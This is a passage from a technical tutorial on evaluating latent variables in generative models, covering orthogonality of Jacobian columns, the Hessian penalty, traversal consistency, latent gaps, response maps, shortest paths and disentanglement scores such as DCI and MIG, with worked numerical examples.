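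The overlap seems to have fallen because the network received the coarse image as an input when it generated the details, not because of the wavelets themselves. When Galperin and Köthe replaced the wavelets with a simpler way of splitting the pixels, the result hardly changed. This makes sense because a detail variable then doesn't have to redraw the digit and can specialize in what the coarse image lacks. The remaining overlap was mostly among the coarse variables.

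For β-VAEs, by contrast, raising $\beta$ did not meaningfully reduce the total correlation. In the models with 100 latent variables, the total correlation rose sharply at a $\beta$ of about 20 to 30, where the models collapsed.

### Are orthogonal changes different in meaning?

Manifold mutual information compares changes in pixels, and two changes that people consider distinct may affect the same pixels. For example, an image might have four pixels, two showing skin and two showing the background. A brighter lamp adds 0.1 to all four, so its column is $(0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$. A lighter skin tone adds 0.1 to only the skin pixels, so its column is $(0.1, 0.1, 0, 0)$. Most people would want a separate latent variable for each change, but the columns are only 45 degrees apart, so the overlap is 0.35 nats.

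There is a decoder with no overlap that generates exactly the same distribution of images. Its columns are approximately

$$(0.138,\; 0.138,\; 0.085,\; 0.085) \quad\text{and}\quad (0.033,\; 0.033,\; -0.053,\; -0.053)$$

The first variable brightens everything, but the skin more than the background. The second brightens the skin and darkens the background. Neither corresponds to the lamp or the skin tone. Training a flow with the overlap penalty would favour this decoder over the one people would choose.

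The measure can also separate latent variables that people would group together. Suppose the walls in a set of rooms can have any colour, and three latent variables control the amounts of red, green and blue in the wall. These variables change different entries of the image, so their overlap is zero, but many people would regard wall colour as one factor.

Even orthogonality depends on how we weight the pixels. The columns $(0.3, 0.3, 0)$ and $(0.2, -0.2, 0)$ are orthogonal, but if we halve the second pixel's weight, they become $(0.3, 0.15, 0)$ and $(0.2, -0.1, 0)$. The angle between them is then 53 degrees, and the overlap is 0.22 nats.

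The main defence of orthogonality comes from independent mechanism analysis, which Gresele and colleagues proposed. Their example is a party at which several microphones record several speakers. Each speaker's voice is a hidden source, and the speaker's position determines how that voice contributes to each recording. The speakers did not choose their positions to suit one another or the microphones. Gresele and colleagues therefore assume that the contributions are not fine-tuned to each other, and express this by requiring the Jacobian columns to be orthogonal.

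Inferring "orthogonal" from "not fine-tuned" is more convincing when the data has many dimensions. With two microphones, two contributions in random directions are usually far from orthogonal, and their overlap averages $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. With 784 pixels, two random directions are typically within about 2 degrees of a right angle, and the average overlap is below 0.001 nats. It is therefore reasonable to expect orthogonality in images if the effects of different factors are unrelated. But the effects of the lamp and the skin tone are not in random directions, since both brighten the same patch of skin. Such cases may be common, because most factors in a picture act on the same few objects.

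Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, go further and treat orthogonal influence as part of what makes something a concept. They point out that statistical independence is a poor criterion, because hair length and gender are correlated but distinct concepts. By their definition, however, the lamp and the skin tone could not both be concepts in the four-pixel image. This can serve as a technical definition, but "concept" then no longer means what people would name in the picture.

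Their experiments do suggest that orthogonality and recognizable factors often occur together. The encoder of a standard VAE adds noise to each latent variable separately, which earlier theoretical work had linked to orthogonal Jacobian columns. Simon and colleagues trained ten models with this encoder and ten with a more flexible one that allows correlated noise. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how far each latent variable encodes only one known factor. With correlated noise allowed, the average score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on two-dimensional shapes and from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D. The drop supports their view, although the more flexible encoder may affect training in other ways. Both datasets are also synthetic, with factors that their designers chose to be separate.

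Simon and colleagues acknowledge that orthogonality alone cannot select the right description. Two distances along the sides of a field, or a distance and a direction from its centre, can describe the position of a ball. In both systems, the coordinate lines cross at right angles everywhere. Simon and colleagues therefore prefer coordinates in which every combination of values can occur. On a rectangular field, this favours the distances along the sides, because the greatest possible distance from the centre depends on the direction. On the ring, it favours angle and radius.

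## Does a latent variable do the same thing everywhere?

Two latent variables can have orthogonal effects at every point and still swap roles from one part of latent space to another. Manifold mutual information would not detect this, because it compares different variables at the same base point. To check whether a variable keeps its role, we have to compare its effects at different base points.

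### When one traversal is enough

When another latent variable $z_j$ moves, the Jacobian column $J_i$ changes at a rate given by the mixed second derivative

$$\frac{\partial J_i}{\partial z_j} = \frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial z_i\,\partial z_j}$$

which has one entry per pixel. Suppose it is zero everywhere for every $j$ other than $i$. Then $J_i$ depends only on $z_i$, and integrating it gives

$$g(z) = a(z_i) + b(z_{\text{rest}})$$

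Raising $z_i$ from $s$ to $t$ now adds the same picture, $a(t) - a(s)$, to every image, so a single traversal shows everything $z_i$ does. A single Jacobian column would not be enough, because $a$ can be nonlinear. If a mixed derivative isn't zero, the change can differ between base points.

An additive decoder is a sum of functions that each depend on a separate latent variable or group of variables. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) shows that such decoders can generate sensible images of combinations that never occurred in training. For example, if the training images contain two objects side by side, and at least one of them is always at the bottom, an additive decoder can learn what each object looks like at each height, then add the two parts to draw both objects at the top. The paper's experiments confirmed that additivity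 was crucial for this.

Few realistic images are additive, however. When one object passes in front of another, their pixel values don't sum. A latent variable that widens a smile has to change different pixels when the head is elsewhere in the picture, so its mixed derivative with head position can't be zero, even though most people would say the variable does the same thing everywhere.

The result also depends on how we record the output. The decoder $x = (e^{z_1+z_2}, e^{-z_1+z_2})$ from an earlier section has nonzero mixed derivatives at every point. If we take the logarithm of each output, the decoder becomes $(z_1+z_2,\; -z_1+z_2)$, which is linear, so its mixed derivatives are all zero.

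### A constant meaning with a changing direction

The ring is a case where the numbers change and the meaning does not. Its columns are orthogonal everywhere, but its mixed derivative is

$$\frac{\partial J_2}{\partial z_1} = 0.022\begin{pmatrix} -\sin(0.44 z_1) \\ \cos(0.44 z_1) \end{pmatrix}$$

which has length 0.022 at every point. Moving $z_2$ from −3 to 3 therefore has a different effect on the output at each value of $z_1$:

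| Value of $z_1$ | Change in the output | Change in radius | Change in angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | (0.07, −0.29) | 0.30 | 0° |
| 0 | (0.30, 0) | 0.30 | 0° |
| 3 | (0.07, 0.29) | 0.30 | 0° |

This decoder is linear in radius and angle, with no interaction. A nonzero mixed derivative of the pixels therefore shows that the change in pixel values varies, but not that the variable's role varies.

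The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so the same vector also describes how $J_1$ changes with $z_2$. However, a change of 0.022 is only 5% of the length of $J_1$ at the centre, but 44% of the length of $J_2$. One unit of $z_1$ turns the direction of the radial change by 25 degrees, while one unit of $z_2$ only makes the movement around the ring 5% longer. Weak latent variables are therefore more likely to look inconsistent, even if the interaction is mutual.

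### Three flows for two moons

A variable's role really does change in one of the three equally accurate two-moons flows whose contour grids an earlier section compared. Galperin and Köthe obtained the different grids by changing what they added to the maximum-likelihood objective:

| Added to the objective | Overlap | Role of each latent variable |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | High | No clear role |
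| Penalty on overlap | Low | One follows the lower crescent, the other the upper |
| Penalty on reconstruction error | Low | One runs along both crescents, the other across them |

In the second flow, the variable that runs along one crescent runs across the other. The overlap penalty allows this because it only requires the two variables to point in different directions at each point.

The shape of the data may even make the swap more likely. In the standard version of this dataset, the upper crescent ends at $(1, 0)$, heading straight down. The middle of the lower crescent, where it is horizontal, lies half a unit below that point, so a coordinate line that follows the upper crescent and then continues straight will cross the lower one at a right angle.

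The third flow has the same kind of reconstruction penalty as the digit flows with a preset cutoff, but here only $z_1$ keeps its encoded value and $z_2$ is set to zero. The penalty is small only if the coordinate line $z_2 = 0$ passes close to every data point, so the line has to run along both crescents. Using this penalty requires deciding in advance how many variables should carry the main variation, which is easy for two moons but not for photographs.

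Galperin and Köthe therefore list two conditions for a good representation. Each latent variable should represent the same feature globally, and different variables should not represent the same feature locally. Low overlap satisfies only the second condition.

### How averages conceal a swap

Suppose $J_1$ has length 1 in one half of latent space and 0.05 in the other, while $J_2$ has the opposite pattern. (This ignores the transition between the halves.) Each column's log length averages −1.5 over the latent space, so both variables have a manifold entropy of −0.08 nats. Two variables whose columns have a constant length of 0.22 would have the same entropies. If the columns are orthogonal, the overlap is also zero in both cases.

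Equal entropies might at least raise suspicion, as the similar values did in the second two-moons flow. A swap is harder to notice when it affects less of latent space. If the variables reverse roles in only 10% of it, the entropies are 1.12 and −1.28 nats, which looks like one important variable and one unimportant one.

The standard deviation of the log length would reveal the even swap, since it is 1.5 for the swap and zero for the constant columns. But it would not detect a variable that changes hair in one region and eyes in another by equal amounts, so we also need to compare directions.

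The averaged unit columns from an earlier section do this. In their 2026 paper, Galperin and Köthe average them over 512 training images and compute

$$1 - \big\|\,\mathbb{E}\big[J_i/\|J_i\|\big]\,\big\|^2$$

This measure is zero if the direction never changes. For the 300 leading variables of their face flows, the average fell from 0.82 without the orthogonality penalty to 0.46, 0.32, 0.14, 0.045 and 0.004 as the penalty's weight rose from 0.01 to 10. With a weight of 1, the ten variables with the highest entropy averaged 0.28, while those beyond rank 1,000, which mostly carry noise, averaged 0.008. A single traversal is therefore least reliable for the variables that matter most to a viewer.

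A high value doesn't prove that a variable's role has changed. The radial variable on the ring has a value of 0.18, which would rise to 1 if the samples were spread evenly around the whole circle, even though the variable would still control radius. A variable that moves the output in one direction for half the samples and in an orthogonal direction for the other half gets only 0.5. We can use the measure to decide where to look, but we have to examine the images to tell whether the role has changed.

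### The Hessian penalty

Peebles, Peebles and colleagues (2020), in *The Hessian Penalty*, used mixed second derivatives to train GANs. For a single output value $G$, the Hessian is the table of all second derivatives, $H_{ij} = \partial^2 G/\partial z_i\partial z_j$. Its off-diagonal entries are the mixed ones, and the penalty is the sum of their squares:

$$\sum_{i\neq j} H_{ij}^2$$

With 12 latent variables there are 66 different mixed derivatives for every output value, which is too many to compute at each training step. Peebles and colleagues instead draw random vectors $v$ whose entries are all 1 or −1 and compute the curvature of $G$ along each one:

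$$v^T H v \approx \frac{G(z+\epsilon v) - 2G(z) + G(z-\epsilon v)}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad \epsilon = 0.1$$

For two latent variables, $v^T H v$ equals $H_{11} + H_{22} + 2H_{12}$ if the entries of $v$ have the same sign, and $H_{11} + H_{22} - 2H_{12}$ if they have opposite signs. The diagonal terms are the same in both cases, so any variation comes from the interaction term $H_{12}$. For any number of latent variables, the variance of $v^T H v$ over random $v$ is exactly twice the penalty.

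Two random vectors per training step are usually enough, and they require five passes through the generator. But the estimate is noisy. If $G = z_1 z_2$, the curvature is 2 or −2, and half the time both vectors give the same value, so the estimated interaction is zero. Someone measuring interaction in a finished model should use many more vectors. The penalty takes the largest estimate across all of an image's output values, which tends to be too high when the estimates are noisy.

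The clearest result comes from a GAN with 12 latent variables, trained on 50,000 photographs of shoes and 50,000 outline drawings of them. Peebles and colleagues moved $z_6$ from −2 to 2 from three random base points. In the original model, the picture changed from a drawing to a photograph at inconsistent values of $z_6$, and from one base point it was never a drawing. After further training with the penalty, the picture changed at $z_6 = 0$ from all three base points. Above zero, varying $z_6$ changed the shoe's style but kept its structure.

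Even the improved $z_6$ is not additive in pixels. Colouring in a boot changes different pixels from colouring in a sandal, so no single difference image could do both. The penalty may allow this because Peebles and colleagues applied it to the network's intermediate layers and not to the final pixels.

They also measured the Hessians of the pixels themselves, in 100 generated images per model. The other datasets are rendered scenes of simple objects, based on a collection called CLEVR. In each pair of numbers below, the first is for a model trained further without the penalty, and the second is for a model trained further by the same amount with it. The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) is a rough measure of image quality, and lower is better.

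| Dataset | Largest entry on the diagonal | Diagonal size relative to off-diagonal | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes and drawings | 65% → 81% | 1.6 → 4.5 | 10.8 → 17.3 |
| One object, 4 factors | 69% → 86% | 1.5 → 5.6 | 3.8 → 6.1 |
| Two objects, 10 factors | 64% → 85% | 1.5 → 3.0 | 5.5 → 7.1 |
| One object, 1 factor | 79% → 88% | 1.5 → 14.6 | 9.0 → 4.5 |
| One object, 4 factors, only 3 latent variables | 75% → 82% | 2.2 → 2.2 | 3.4 → 26.8 |

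Interactions weakened in the first four cases, usually with some loss of image quality. When there were fewer latent variables than factors, the ratio didn't improve and the images became much worse.

A generator can also lower the penalty by ignoring latent variables, since a variable with no effect has no interactions. On the scenes with one factor, 11 of the 12 variables ended up with almost no effect. A variable that acts consistently can still control several factors. In the scenes with two objects, one variable changed the colours of both, although the colours were independent in the training data.

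Peebles and colleagues found that the variable $z_{11}$ in BigGAN has a less consistent effect. It roughly controls which way a golden retriever faces, but dogs with the same value still faced different ways. Without changing the generator, they used the penalty to find a direction in latent space that combines many latent variables. When the dogs were turned along this direction, they stayed aligned.

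### Comparing shapes instead of pixels

On the ring, comparing pixel changes made a consistent variable look inconsistent. Zhou, Zelikman and colleagues avoid this problem in *Evaluating the Disentanglement of Deep Generative Models with Manifold Topology* (2020). They hold one latent variable fixed, let the others vary, and compare only the topology of the latent manifolds, such as whether they have holes.

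Their example is the surface of a cylinder, with one latent variable for the angle and one for the height. Fixing the angle at any value leaves a straight line, which has no hole, while fixing the height at any value leaves a circle, which has one. If a variable controlled height in one region and angle in another, the shape left by fixing it could change.

The method has six steps:

1. Draw many latent vectors from the prior.
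2. Set one latent variable to the same value in all of them, and decode.
3. Convert each image into 64 features with a network trained to recognise images.
4. Connect points that lie within a certain distance of each other, increase the distance gradually, and record how long each hole lasts before it fills in.
5. Repeat this for several values of the variable and average the records into one signature.
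6. Group variables with similar signatures, and score the model by the similarity within groups minus the similarity between groups.

Zhou and colleagues applied this to seven VAE and InfoGAN variants on dSprites (two-dimensional shapes with five known factors) and on CelebA faces. They also tested two more GANs on CelebA and another two on CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 higher-resolution faces. A second version of the score compares the signatures with those of real images grouped by known factors.

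On dSprites, the first version ranked the models much like the mutual information gap, which measures how clearly one latent variable stands out as the most informative about each factor. The exception was the β-VAE, whose score varied widely between runs. The second version mostly agreed with a classifier-based score. On CelebA-HQ, the ranking matched that of perceptual path length, a measure of how smoothly images change, but with only two models this would happen half the time by chance. The other scores came from earlier publications, so the comparison covers the same types of model but not the same trained networks.

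Step 5 averages over the values of the held variable before any comparison, so the final score doesn't measure how much the shape changed between those values. Comparing the separate records from step 4 would test more directly whether a variable keeps its role.

Even then, the same topology would not establish the same role. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that different factors can result in the same topology, as horizontal and vertical position may, though they consider complete symmetry unlikely in complex data. The method also measures only holes, which it estimates from samples.

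In a flow, this method can miss even a reversal of the latent variables' roles. A flow's decoder is invertible and its latent variables can take any value, so holding one of them fixed always leaves a manifold without holes. In the two-moons flow with swapped roles, that manifold is an open curve in both crescents, so the exact topology is the same everywhere although the roles are reversed. Any difference the method finds in a flow must come from regions with so few samples that they resemble holes.

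### Repeating the traversal

The most direct test is to repeat the traversal from many base points. Choose two values $s$ and $t$ for $z_i$, decode both from each base point, and subtract the first image from the second to get a difference $\Delta$. Besides the average length of $\Delta$ and its standard deviation, one can report

$$1 - \frac{\|\text{mean of }\Delta\|^2}{\text{mean of }\|\Delta\|^2}$$

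This is zero only if the difference is identical at every base point. It resembles the direction measure above, but it covers a large step and gives more weight to base points where the change is large. If there is a way to measure a property of interest in each output, such as the angle of a head, its change should be reported in the same way. On the ring, with steps from −3 to 3 and base points drawn from the prior, the results are:

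| Quantity | Moving $z_1$ | Moving $z_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Length of $\Delta$, mean ± standard deviation | 1.94 ± 0.10 | 0.30 ± 0 |
| Spread of $\Delta$ | 0.003 | 0.18 |
| Change in angle | 151° ± 0° | 0° ± 0° |
| Change in radius | 0 ± 0 | 0.30 ± 0 |

Both variables are perfectly consistent when measured as angle and radius, but $z_2$ would look more consistent by the length alone, and $z_1$ by the spread of $\Delta$. Using several pairs of values helps because changes in opposite directions can cancel between the two ends of a traversal.

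With more base points, one can expect to find rarer exceptions. If a variable behaves differently in 5% of latent space, the chance of missing this is 86% with three random base points, 36% with 20, and less than 1% with 100. With seven values per traversal, 100 base points take 700 decodings per latent variable, which is practical for most decoders. Encoded images are usually safer base points than random ones, which may lie outside the data.

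The individual differences are also worth plotting, because a standard deviation can't distinguish a role that drifts gradually from one that switches. A switch would show up as two clusters. One should then print a traversal from each cluster, because the average change may not resemble the change in either.

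## What happens when a traversal leaves the data?

A traversal can leave the data even when it starts from an encoded image, because moving $z_i$ to −3 or 3 can lead to a latent vector unlike that of any training image. The decoder still outputs a picture. What we can learn from that picture depends on why no training image has a similar latent vector.

### Far values, gaps and missing combinations

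Often the value of $z_i$ is outside its usual range. In *On the "Steerability" of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019) moved far along directions in BigGAN's latent space that zoom, shift or recolour a picture. Zooming in on a Persian cat enlarged it only up to a point, and zooming out eventually made the picture unrealistic. These directions combine many latent variables, but a single one can also stop having an effect, as in Kingma and Welling's digit decoder, where the coordinate lines converge at the ends.

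A traversal that leaves the data can also produce normal-looking pictures. In *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021) trained VAEs with two latent variables on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. The encoded images lay near the centre of the latent space, but outputs at the edges of a map from −4 to 4 were still recognizable. A recognizable picture therefore doesn't show that training images have similar latent vectors.

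A traversal can leave the data without reaching extreme values if it crosses one of White's dead zones, a gap where the prior has probability but the aggregate posterior has almost none. Suppose the data consist of two equally common numbers, −1 and 1, and a VAE with one latent variable has an encoder that outputs the mean $f(x) = 0.95x$ and a standard deviation of 0.3. The aggregate posterior then has mean 0 and variance 0.99, almost the same as the prior, but it is concentrated around −0.95 and 0.95. The interval from −0.3 to 0.3 contains 24% of the prior's probability but only 1.5% of the aggregate posterior's.

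The decoder with the smallest squared error for this encoder is $g(z) = \tanh(10.6z)$. A traversal from −3 to 3 in steps of 1 gives −1, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The 0 in the middle is the average of the two data values and never occurs in the data. With images, the middle output would be a blend of two pictures.

*Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs* (Dutta, Amballa and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such gaps matter. They kept a trained VAE's decoder unchanged and learned to draw latent vectors from where the encoded images lie. On celebrity photographs, the FID fell from 48.7 to 39.0, and to 35.9 when they also selected among 500 candidates for each image. Since the decoder was the same, about a quarter of the original FID came from decoding latent vectors away from the encoded images.

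*Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization* (2022), however, found no gaps in ordinary VAEs for sentences. Gaps appeared only after changes meant to keep the latent variables informative. This makes sense because an encoder that stores nothing outputs the prior for every sentence, so the average over sentences also matches the prior and leaves no gaps. The absence of gaps is therefore not by itself a sign of a good model.

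Finally, the data may lack a combination of factors. Jahanian and colleagues found a direction that turns red sports cars blue but does not recolour fire trucks. They attribute this to the training photographs, in which nearly all fire trucks are red. Someone who tried only fire trucks would conclude that the direction does not affect colour. An additive decoder, by contrast, can generate some combinations absent from its training data, so the result also depends on the kind of decoder.

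Comparing $z_i$ with its range over the encoded images detects only values outside that range. Detecting a gap between encoded images requires comparing whole latent vectors, for instance by measuring the distance to the nearest encoded image. Detecting a missing combination of two properties requires searching the training images for examples that have both.

In all three cases, the output shows what the decoder does at that latent vector but not how the data vary, because few or no training images constrained the decoder there. If a face becomes distorted at $z_5 = 3$, we shouldn't count distortion as part of the role of $z_5$.

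### The latent response

With an encoder, one can test a latent vector by decoding it and encoding the result. The latent response is

$$h(z) = f(g(z))$$

where $f$ gives the mean of the encoder's distribution. The difference $h(z) - z$ is an arrow from the original latent vector to the one that comes back.

Leeb and colleagues explain why the arrow tends to point towards encoded data. During training, a VAE adds noise to each image's latent vector, and the decoder must still reproduce the image, so it learns to ignore small displacements. If $z$ is an encoded image's latent vector $s$ plus a displacement $u$, the decoder outputs nearly the same image as for $s$, and encoding that image gives approximately $s$. The arrow is then about $-u$, and its length is about the distance from $z$ to $s$. This fails if the decoder doesn't remove the displacement, or if the encoder handles generated images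 differently from real ones.

For the two-number example, the responses are:

| $z$ | $g(z)$ | $h(z)$ | $h(z) - z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.00 | −0.95 | 1.05 |
| −0.95 | −1.00 | −0.95 | 0 |
| −0.2 | −0.97 | −0.92 | −0.72 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 | −1.05 |

At $z = 2$, the arrow points back to the nearer heap and has the right length. At $z = 0$, in the middle of the gap, the pulls towards the two heaps cancel, so the arrow has length zero. A short arrow therefore doesn't prove that there are data nearby.

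The neighbouring arrows distinguish the two cases. Around 0.95 they point inwards, and around 0 they point outwards. The divergence of the arrows measures this, and in one dimension it is just the derivative of $h(z) - z$. It is −1 at the heaps and about 9 in the middle of the gap. Leeb and colleagues also use a mean curvature that depends only on the arrows' directions:

$$H = -\frac12\,\nabla\cdot\frac{h(z)-z}{\|h(z)-z\|}$$

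It is high where arrows converge. A response map shows such a quantity over a two-dimensional grid of latent points.

### The double helix

Leeb and colleagues' main illustration is a dataset of 1,024 points on two intertwined strands:

$$x = \big(\cos(\pi(t+n)),\; \sin(\pi(t+n)),\; t\big) + \text{noise}$$

The height $t$ varies from −1 to 1, and $n$ is 0 on one strand and 1 on the other. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The strands are always at least about 0.95 apart, so any path from one to the other has to cross empty space.

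In one experiment, researchers trained a VAE with two latent variables and picked two encoded points. When decoded, the straight line between them in latent space jumped twice from one strand of the data to the other. They then computed the response map and searched for a path that stayed where the curvature was high. This path was longer and bent in latent space, and its decoded outputs followed the strand.

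A similar comparison on images from 3D-Shapes (called Shapes3D in earlier sections) varied two of the 24 latent variables in a β-VAE with $\beta = 4$. The straight path produced blurry, unrealistic shadows halfway along, while the path guided by the response map avoided them. Someone who saw only the straight path might think that these two variables control how blurred a shadow is.

The decoder can draw clean images in some gaps. Two other latent variables of the same model encoded the colour of the floor, and the encoded images formed ten tight clusters, one for each colour. Much of the space between clusters was empty, but the decoder still drew clean floors there because the region it decoded as each colour extended well beyond that colour's cluster. In a traversal, the floor therefore stays one colour for long stretches and then switches suddenly, even though no picture looks wrong.

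### Limits of response maps

Like a contour grid, a response map covers two latent variables at a time and depends on the values at which the others are fixed. A model with 24 variables has 276 pairs. Leeb and colleagues choose which pairs to map using a matrix of average responses, described in the next section. Their maps follow the latent axes, so structure that runs diagonally across several variables is hard to see. They tested mainly synthetic datasets and simple images, and say that the maps don't scale well to the large latent spaces of high-quality image models.

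The encoder can also hide a gap. *Vacant Holes for Unsupervised Detection of the Outliers in Compact Latent Representation* (2023) describes a VAE trained only on the digits 0 and 1. Its encoder placed most images of the digit 9 in the gap between the two classes. If a decoder produces an equally unfamiliar output from a point in a gap, the encoder may map it back to the same gap, and the response is then small.

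A flow's encoder inverts its decoder exactly, so $h(z) = z$ everywhere, even where there are no data, and $h$ cannot reveal any gaps. A basic GAN has no encoder, and one trained afterwards would add its own errors.

Conversely, the response can be large even when the latent space has no gaps. Take a linear VAE with $g(z) = z$ and output noise of variance 0.25, fitted to data that follow this model exactly. The best encoder has mean $0.8x$ and variance 0.2. The aggregate posterior then equals the prior, so it leaves no gaps in the latent space. Yet $h(z) = 0.8z$, so at $z = 2$ the arrow has length 0.4 and points towards the centre, where encoded data are densest.

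*Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (Fumero, Moschella and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version of this. Under certain assumptions, the arrow is locally proportional to the gradient of $\log q(z)$, where $q(z)$ is the density of encoded data, so it points in the direction of that density's fastest increase. One assumption is that $h$ brings neighbouring points closer together. In the two-number example, $h$ instead pushes points near zero apart by a factor of ten, so the theorem doesn't cover the middle of the gap.

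Fumero and colleagues avoid two-dimensional maps by applying $h$ repeatedly and following the resulting path. They tested this on a large image model trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. For each new image, they measured the distance between its path and the endpoints of paths that began at 2,000 training images. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet pictures, the method wrongly accepted 26% to 30% of pictures from four other datasets. A method based on distances between encoded images wrongly accepted 35% to 100%, but it was a weak baseline because it separated the pictures worse than guessing would on two of the datasets. Still, the result shows that responses carry information about the data in a realistic model. But the experiment classified whole images and didn't test individual steps of a traversal.

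### Shortest paths

Another way to avoid a bad straight line is to look for the path along which the output changes least. If the latent vector takes a small step $v$, the output moves by $Jv$, and the squared distance is

$$\|Jv\|^2 = v^T J^T J\, v$$

The matrix $J^TJ$ is called the pullback metric because it carries distances in data space back to latent space. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the Jacobian columns, and its other entries are their dot products. The length of a latent path $\gamma(t)$ is

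$$\int_0^1 \sqrt{\dot\gamma(t)^T\, J^T J\, \dot\gamma(t)}\;dt$$

A shortest path minimizes this integral between two endpoints. In practice, one can place a chain of points on a straight line between the endpoints, decode them, and adjust the intermediate points until the total distance between successive outputs stops falling.

On the ring, the points $z = (-3, 0)$ and $z = (3, 0)$ differ only in $z_1$. The traversal of $z_1$ connects them by an arc of length 2.64, while the shortest path in the plane is the straight chord, with length 1.94. Following the chord requires changing $z_2$ as well, from 0 down to −15 at the halfway point and back to 0.

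In most nonlinear decoders, a shortest path also changes latent variables other than $z_1$, since nothing in its definition keeps them fixed. The path shows the smallest total change that turns one output into another, so we can't use it to describe the role of $z_1$ as we would use a traversal, which changes only $z_1$.

The chord also passes through the empty middle of the ring. The prior almost never produces $z_2 = -15$, but the pullback metric depends only on distances between outputs, not on how common they are. The double helix has the same problem. If a decoder crossed the space between the strands in straight lines, two jumps totaling 1.9 units would climb as far as 6.0 units of strand, so the shortest path might well jump.

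Martinez and Williams (2026), in *Quasi Monte Carlo Methods Enable Extremely Low-Dimensional Deep Generative Models*, use the density of the data to build paths. They connect neighbouring points on a latent grid, give steps into sparse regions a higher weight, and find the path with the lowest total weight. This path stays near the data but still changes several latent variables.

One can also train the decoder so that straight lines are already close to shortest paths. *Enforcing Latent Euclidean Geometry in Single-Cell VAEs for Manifold Interpolation* (Palma, Rybakov et al., 2025) does this for gene counts in cells by penalizing the difference between the pullback metric and a multiple of the identity matrix. Its decoder outputs the parameters of a probability distribution, so the metric measures changes in that distribution rather than plain distance. If the penalty for an ordinary decoder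 reached zero everywhere, a traversal would be a shortest path. But every Jacobian column would then have the same length, so all latent variables would have equal manifold entropy and we couldn't rank them.

### Abrupt changes between classes

Like the flows in an earlier section, any continuous decoder must map some latent vectors to points between separate classes. Training can narrow the region where this happens but can't remove it. In the two-number example, 97% of the change from −1 to 1 takes place between $z = -0.2$ and $z = 0.2$, which contains only 0.6% of the encoded data.

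Martinez and Williams observed such crossings in models with two latent variables, where one can check the entire latent space. They train the decoder directly, without an encoder, on a grid of latent points that evenly covers a square. On handwritten digits, most traversals changed smoothly, with abrupt changes at what appeared to be class boundaries. The Jacobian was largest along these boundaries, where the encoded digits were also sparse.

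The same pattern appeared in recordings of gerbil calls. The sound changed abruptly when a traversal crossed a boundary but hardly changed when it moved alongside one. The map for 3D-Shapes, where all factors except the object's shape vary continuously, had no such ridges, so they seem to come from the data rather than the method. If a traversal changes abruptly, one should check the size of the Jacobian there before concluding that the latent variable works like a switch.

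For a flow, the density formula gives the stretching needed to cross the gap between two classes. If the density in the gap should be 0.001 where the prior's density is 0.4, a flow with one latent variable needs a Jacobian column of length 400. If the density should be zero, no finite length is enough. Galperin and Köthe point out that their orthogonality penalty makes this harder, since it favours a smooth grid. Photographs of faces largely avoid the problem because they form a single class.

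### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that a diffusion model's aggregate posterior equals the prior by construction, because the model adds noise to the training images until only noise is left. The aggregate posterior therefore has none of the gaps found in VAEs.

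Traversals don't become easier, however. The noise has as many dimensions as the data, and each of its variables is just the noise in one pixel value, or in one value of a compressed image. We have no reason to expect one of these variables to control a recognizable feature. Saito and Matsubara (2025), in *Be Tangential to Manifold*, add that without a smaller latent space, it is unclear how to define a meaningful pullback metric.

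One alternative is to measure distances using the score function, which the model learns to remove noise. At a noisy image $x$, the score $s(x)$ is the gradient of the log density. Its Jacobian $J_s$ describes how the score changes when $x$ moves, and the distance metric is $J_s^TJ_s$.

For example, suppose the data lie on a horizontal line in the plane, normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and noise with standard deviation 0.1 is added in both directions. The noisy data then have variance 1.01 along the line and 0.01 across it, so the score is $(-x_1/1.01,\; -x_2/0.01)$. Moving one unit along the line changes the score by 0.99, while moving one unit across it changes the score by 100. A path that keeps the change in the score small therefore runs parallel to the data.

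Saito and Matsubara prefer this to following the highest density, because the most probable images under a diffusion model are often too smooth. In their tests on synthetic data, images and video frames, their paths gave more natural transitions than earlier methods. Each path connects two chosen images and changes many noise variables at once, so it doesn't show what any single variable controls.

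## Do the changes match factors that people recognise?

A traversal can stay close to the encoded data and still leave open what the latent variable does. To say that $z_5$ controls which way a face looks, someone has to connect the changing pictures with a factor that people recognise. There are two different claims one could make:

- Among encoded images, the value of $z_5$ predicts which way the face looks.
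- Among decoded images, changing $z_5$ turns the face.

Being able to predict a factor from a latent variable doesn't imply that changing the variable changes the factor, or vice versa. Suppose that tall people often wear hats in the training photographs, and that a model stores height in $z_1$ and hats in $z_2$. Then $z_1$ predicts hats fairly well, but raising $z_1$ alone makes the person taller without changing the hat. Conversely, suppose that a decoder draws an object at the horizontal position $z_1 z_2$. Knowing only $z_1$ doesn't help to guess whether the object is left or right of the centre, yet changing $z_1$ moves the object at almost every base point.

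### Scores computed from the encoder

Two widely used scores, DCI and MIG, test the first claim. Both need a dataset with known factors, such as dSprites, which consists of images of two-dimensional shapes.

Eastwood and Williams proposed DCI, which stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, in 2018. One trains a predictor of each factor from the latent vector and records how much each prediction relies on each latent variable. Disentanglement is high if each latent variable matters for only one factor, and completeness is high if each factor relies on only a few latent variables. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

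The mutual information gap (MIG) compares the two latent variables that carry the most information about a factor. It is the difference between their mutual information with the factor, divided by the factor's entropy and averaged over the factors. If three shapes are equally common, for example, the entropy of shape is 1.10 nats. If $z_1$ carries 0.8 nats about shape and $z_2$ carries 0.2, the gap for shape is 0.6/1.10, or 0.55.

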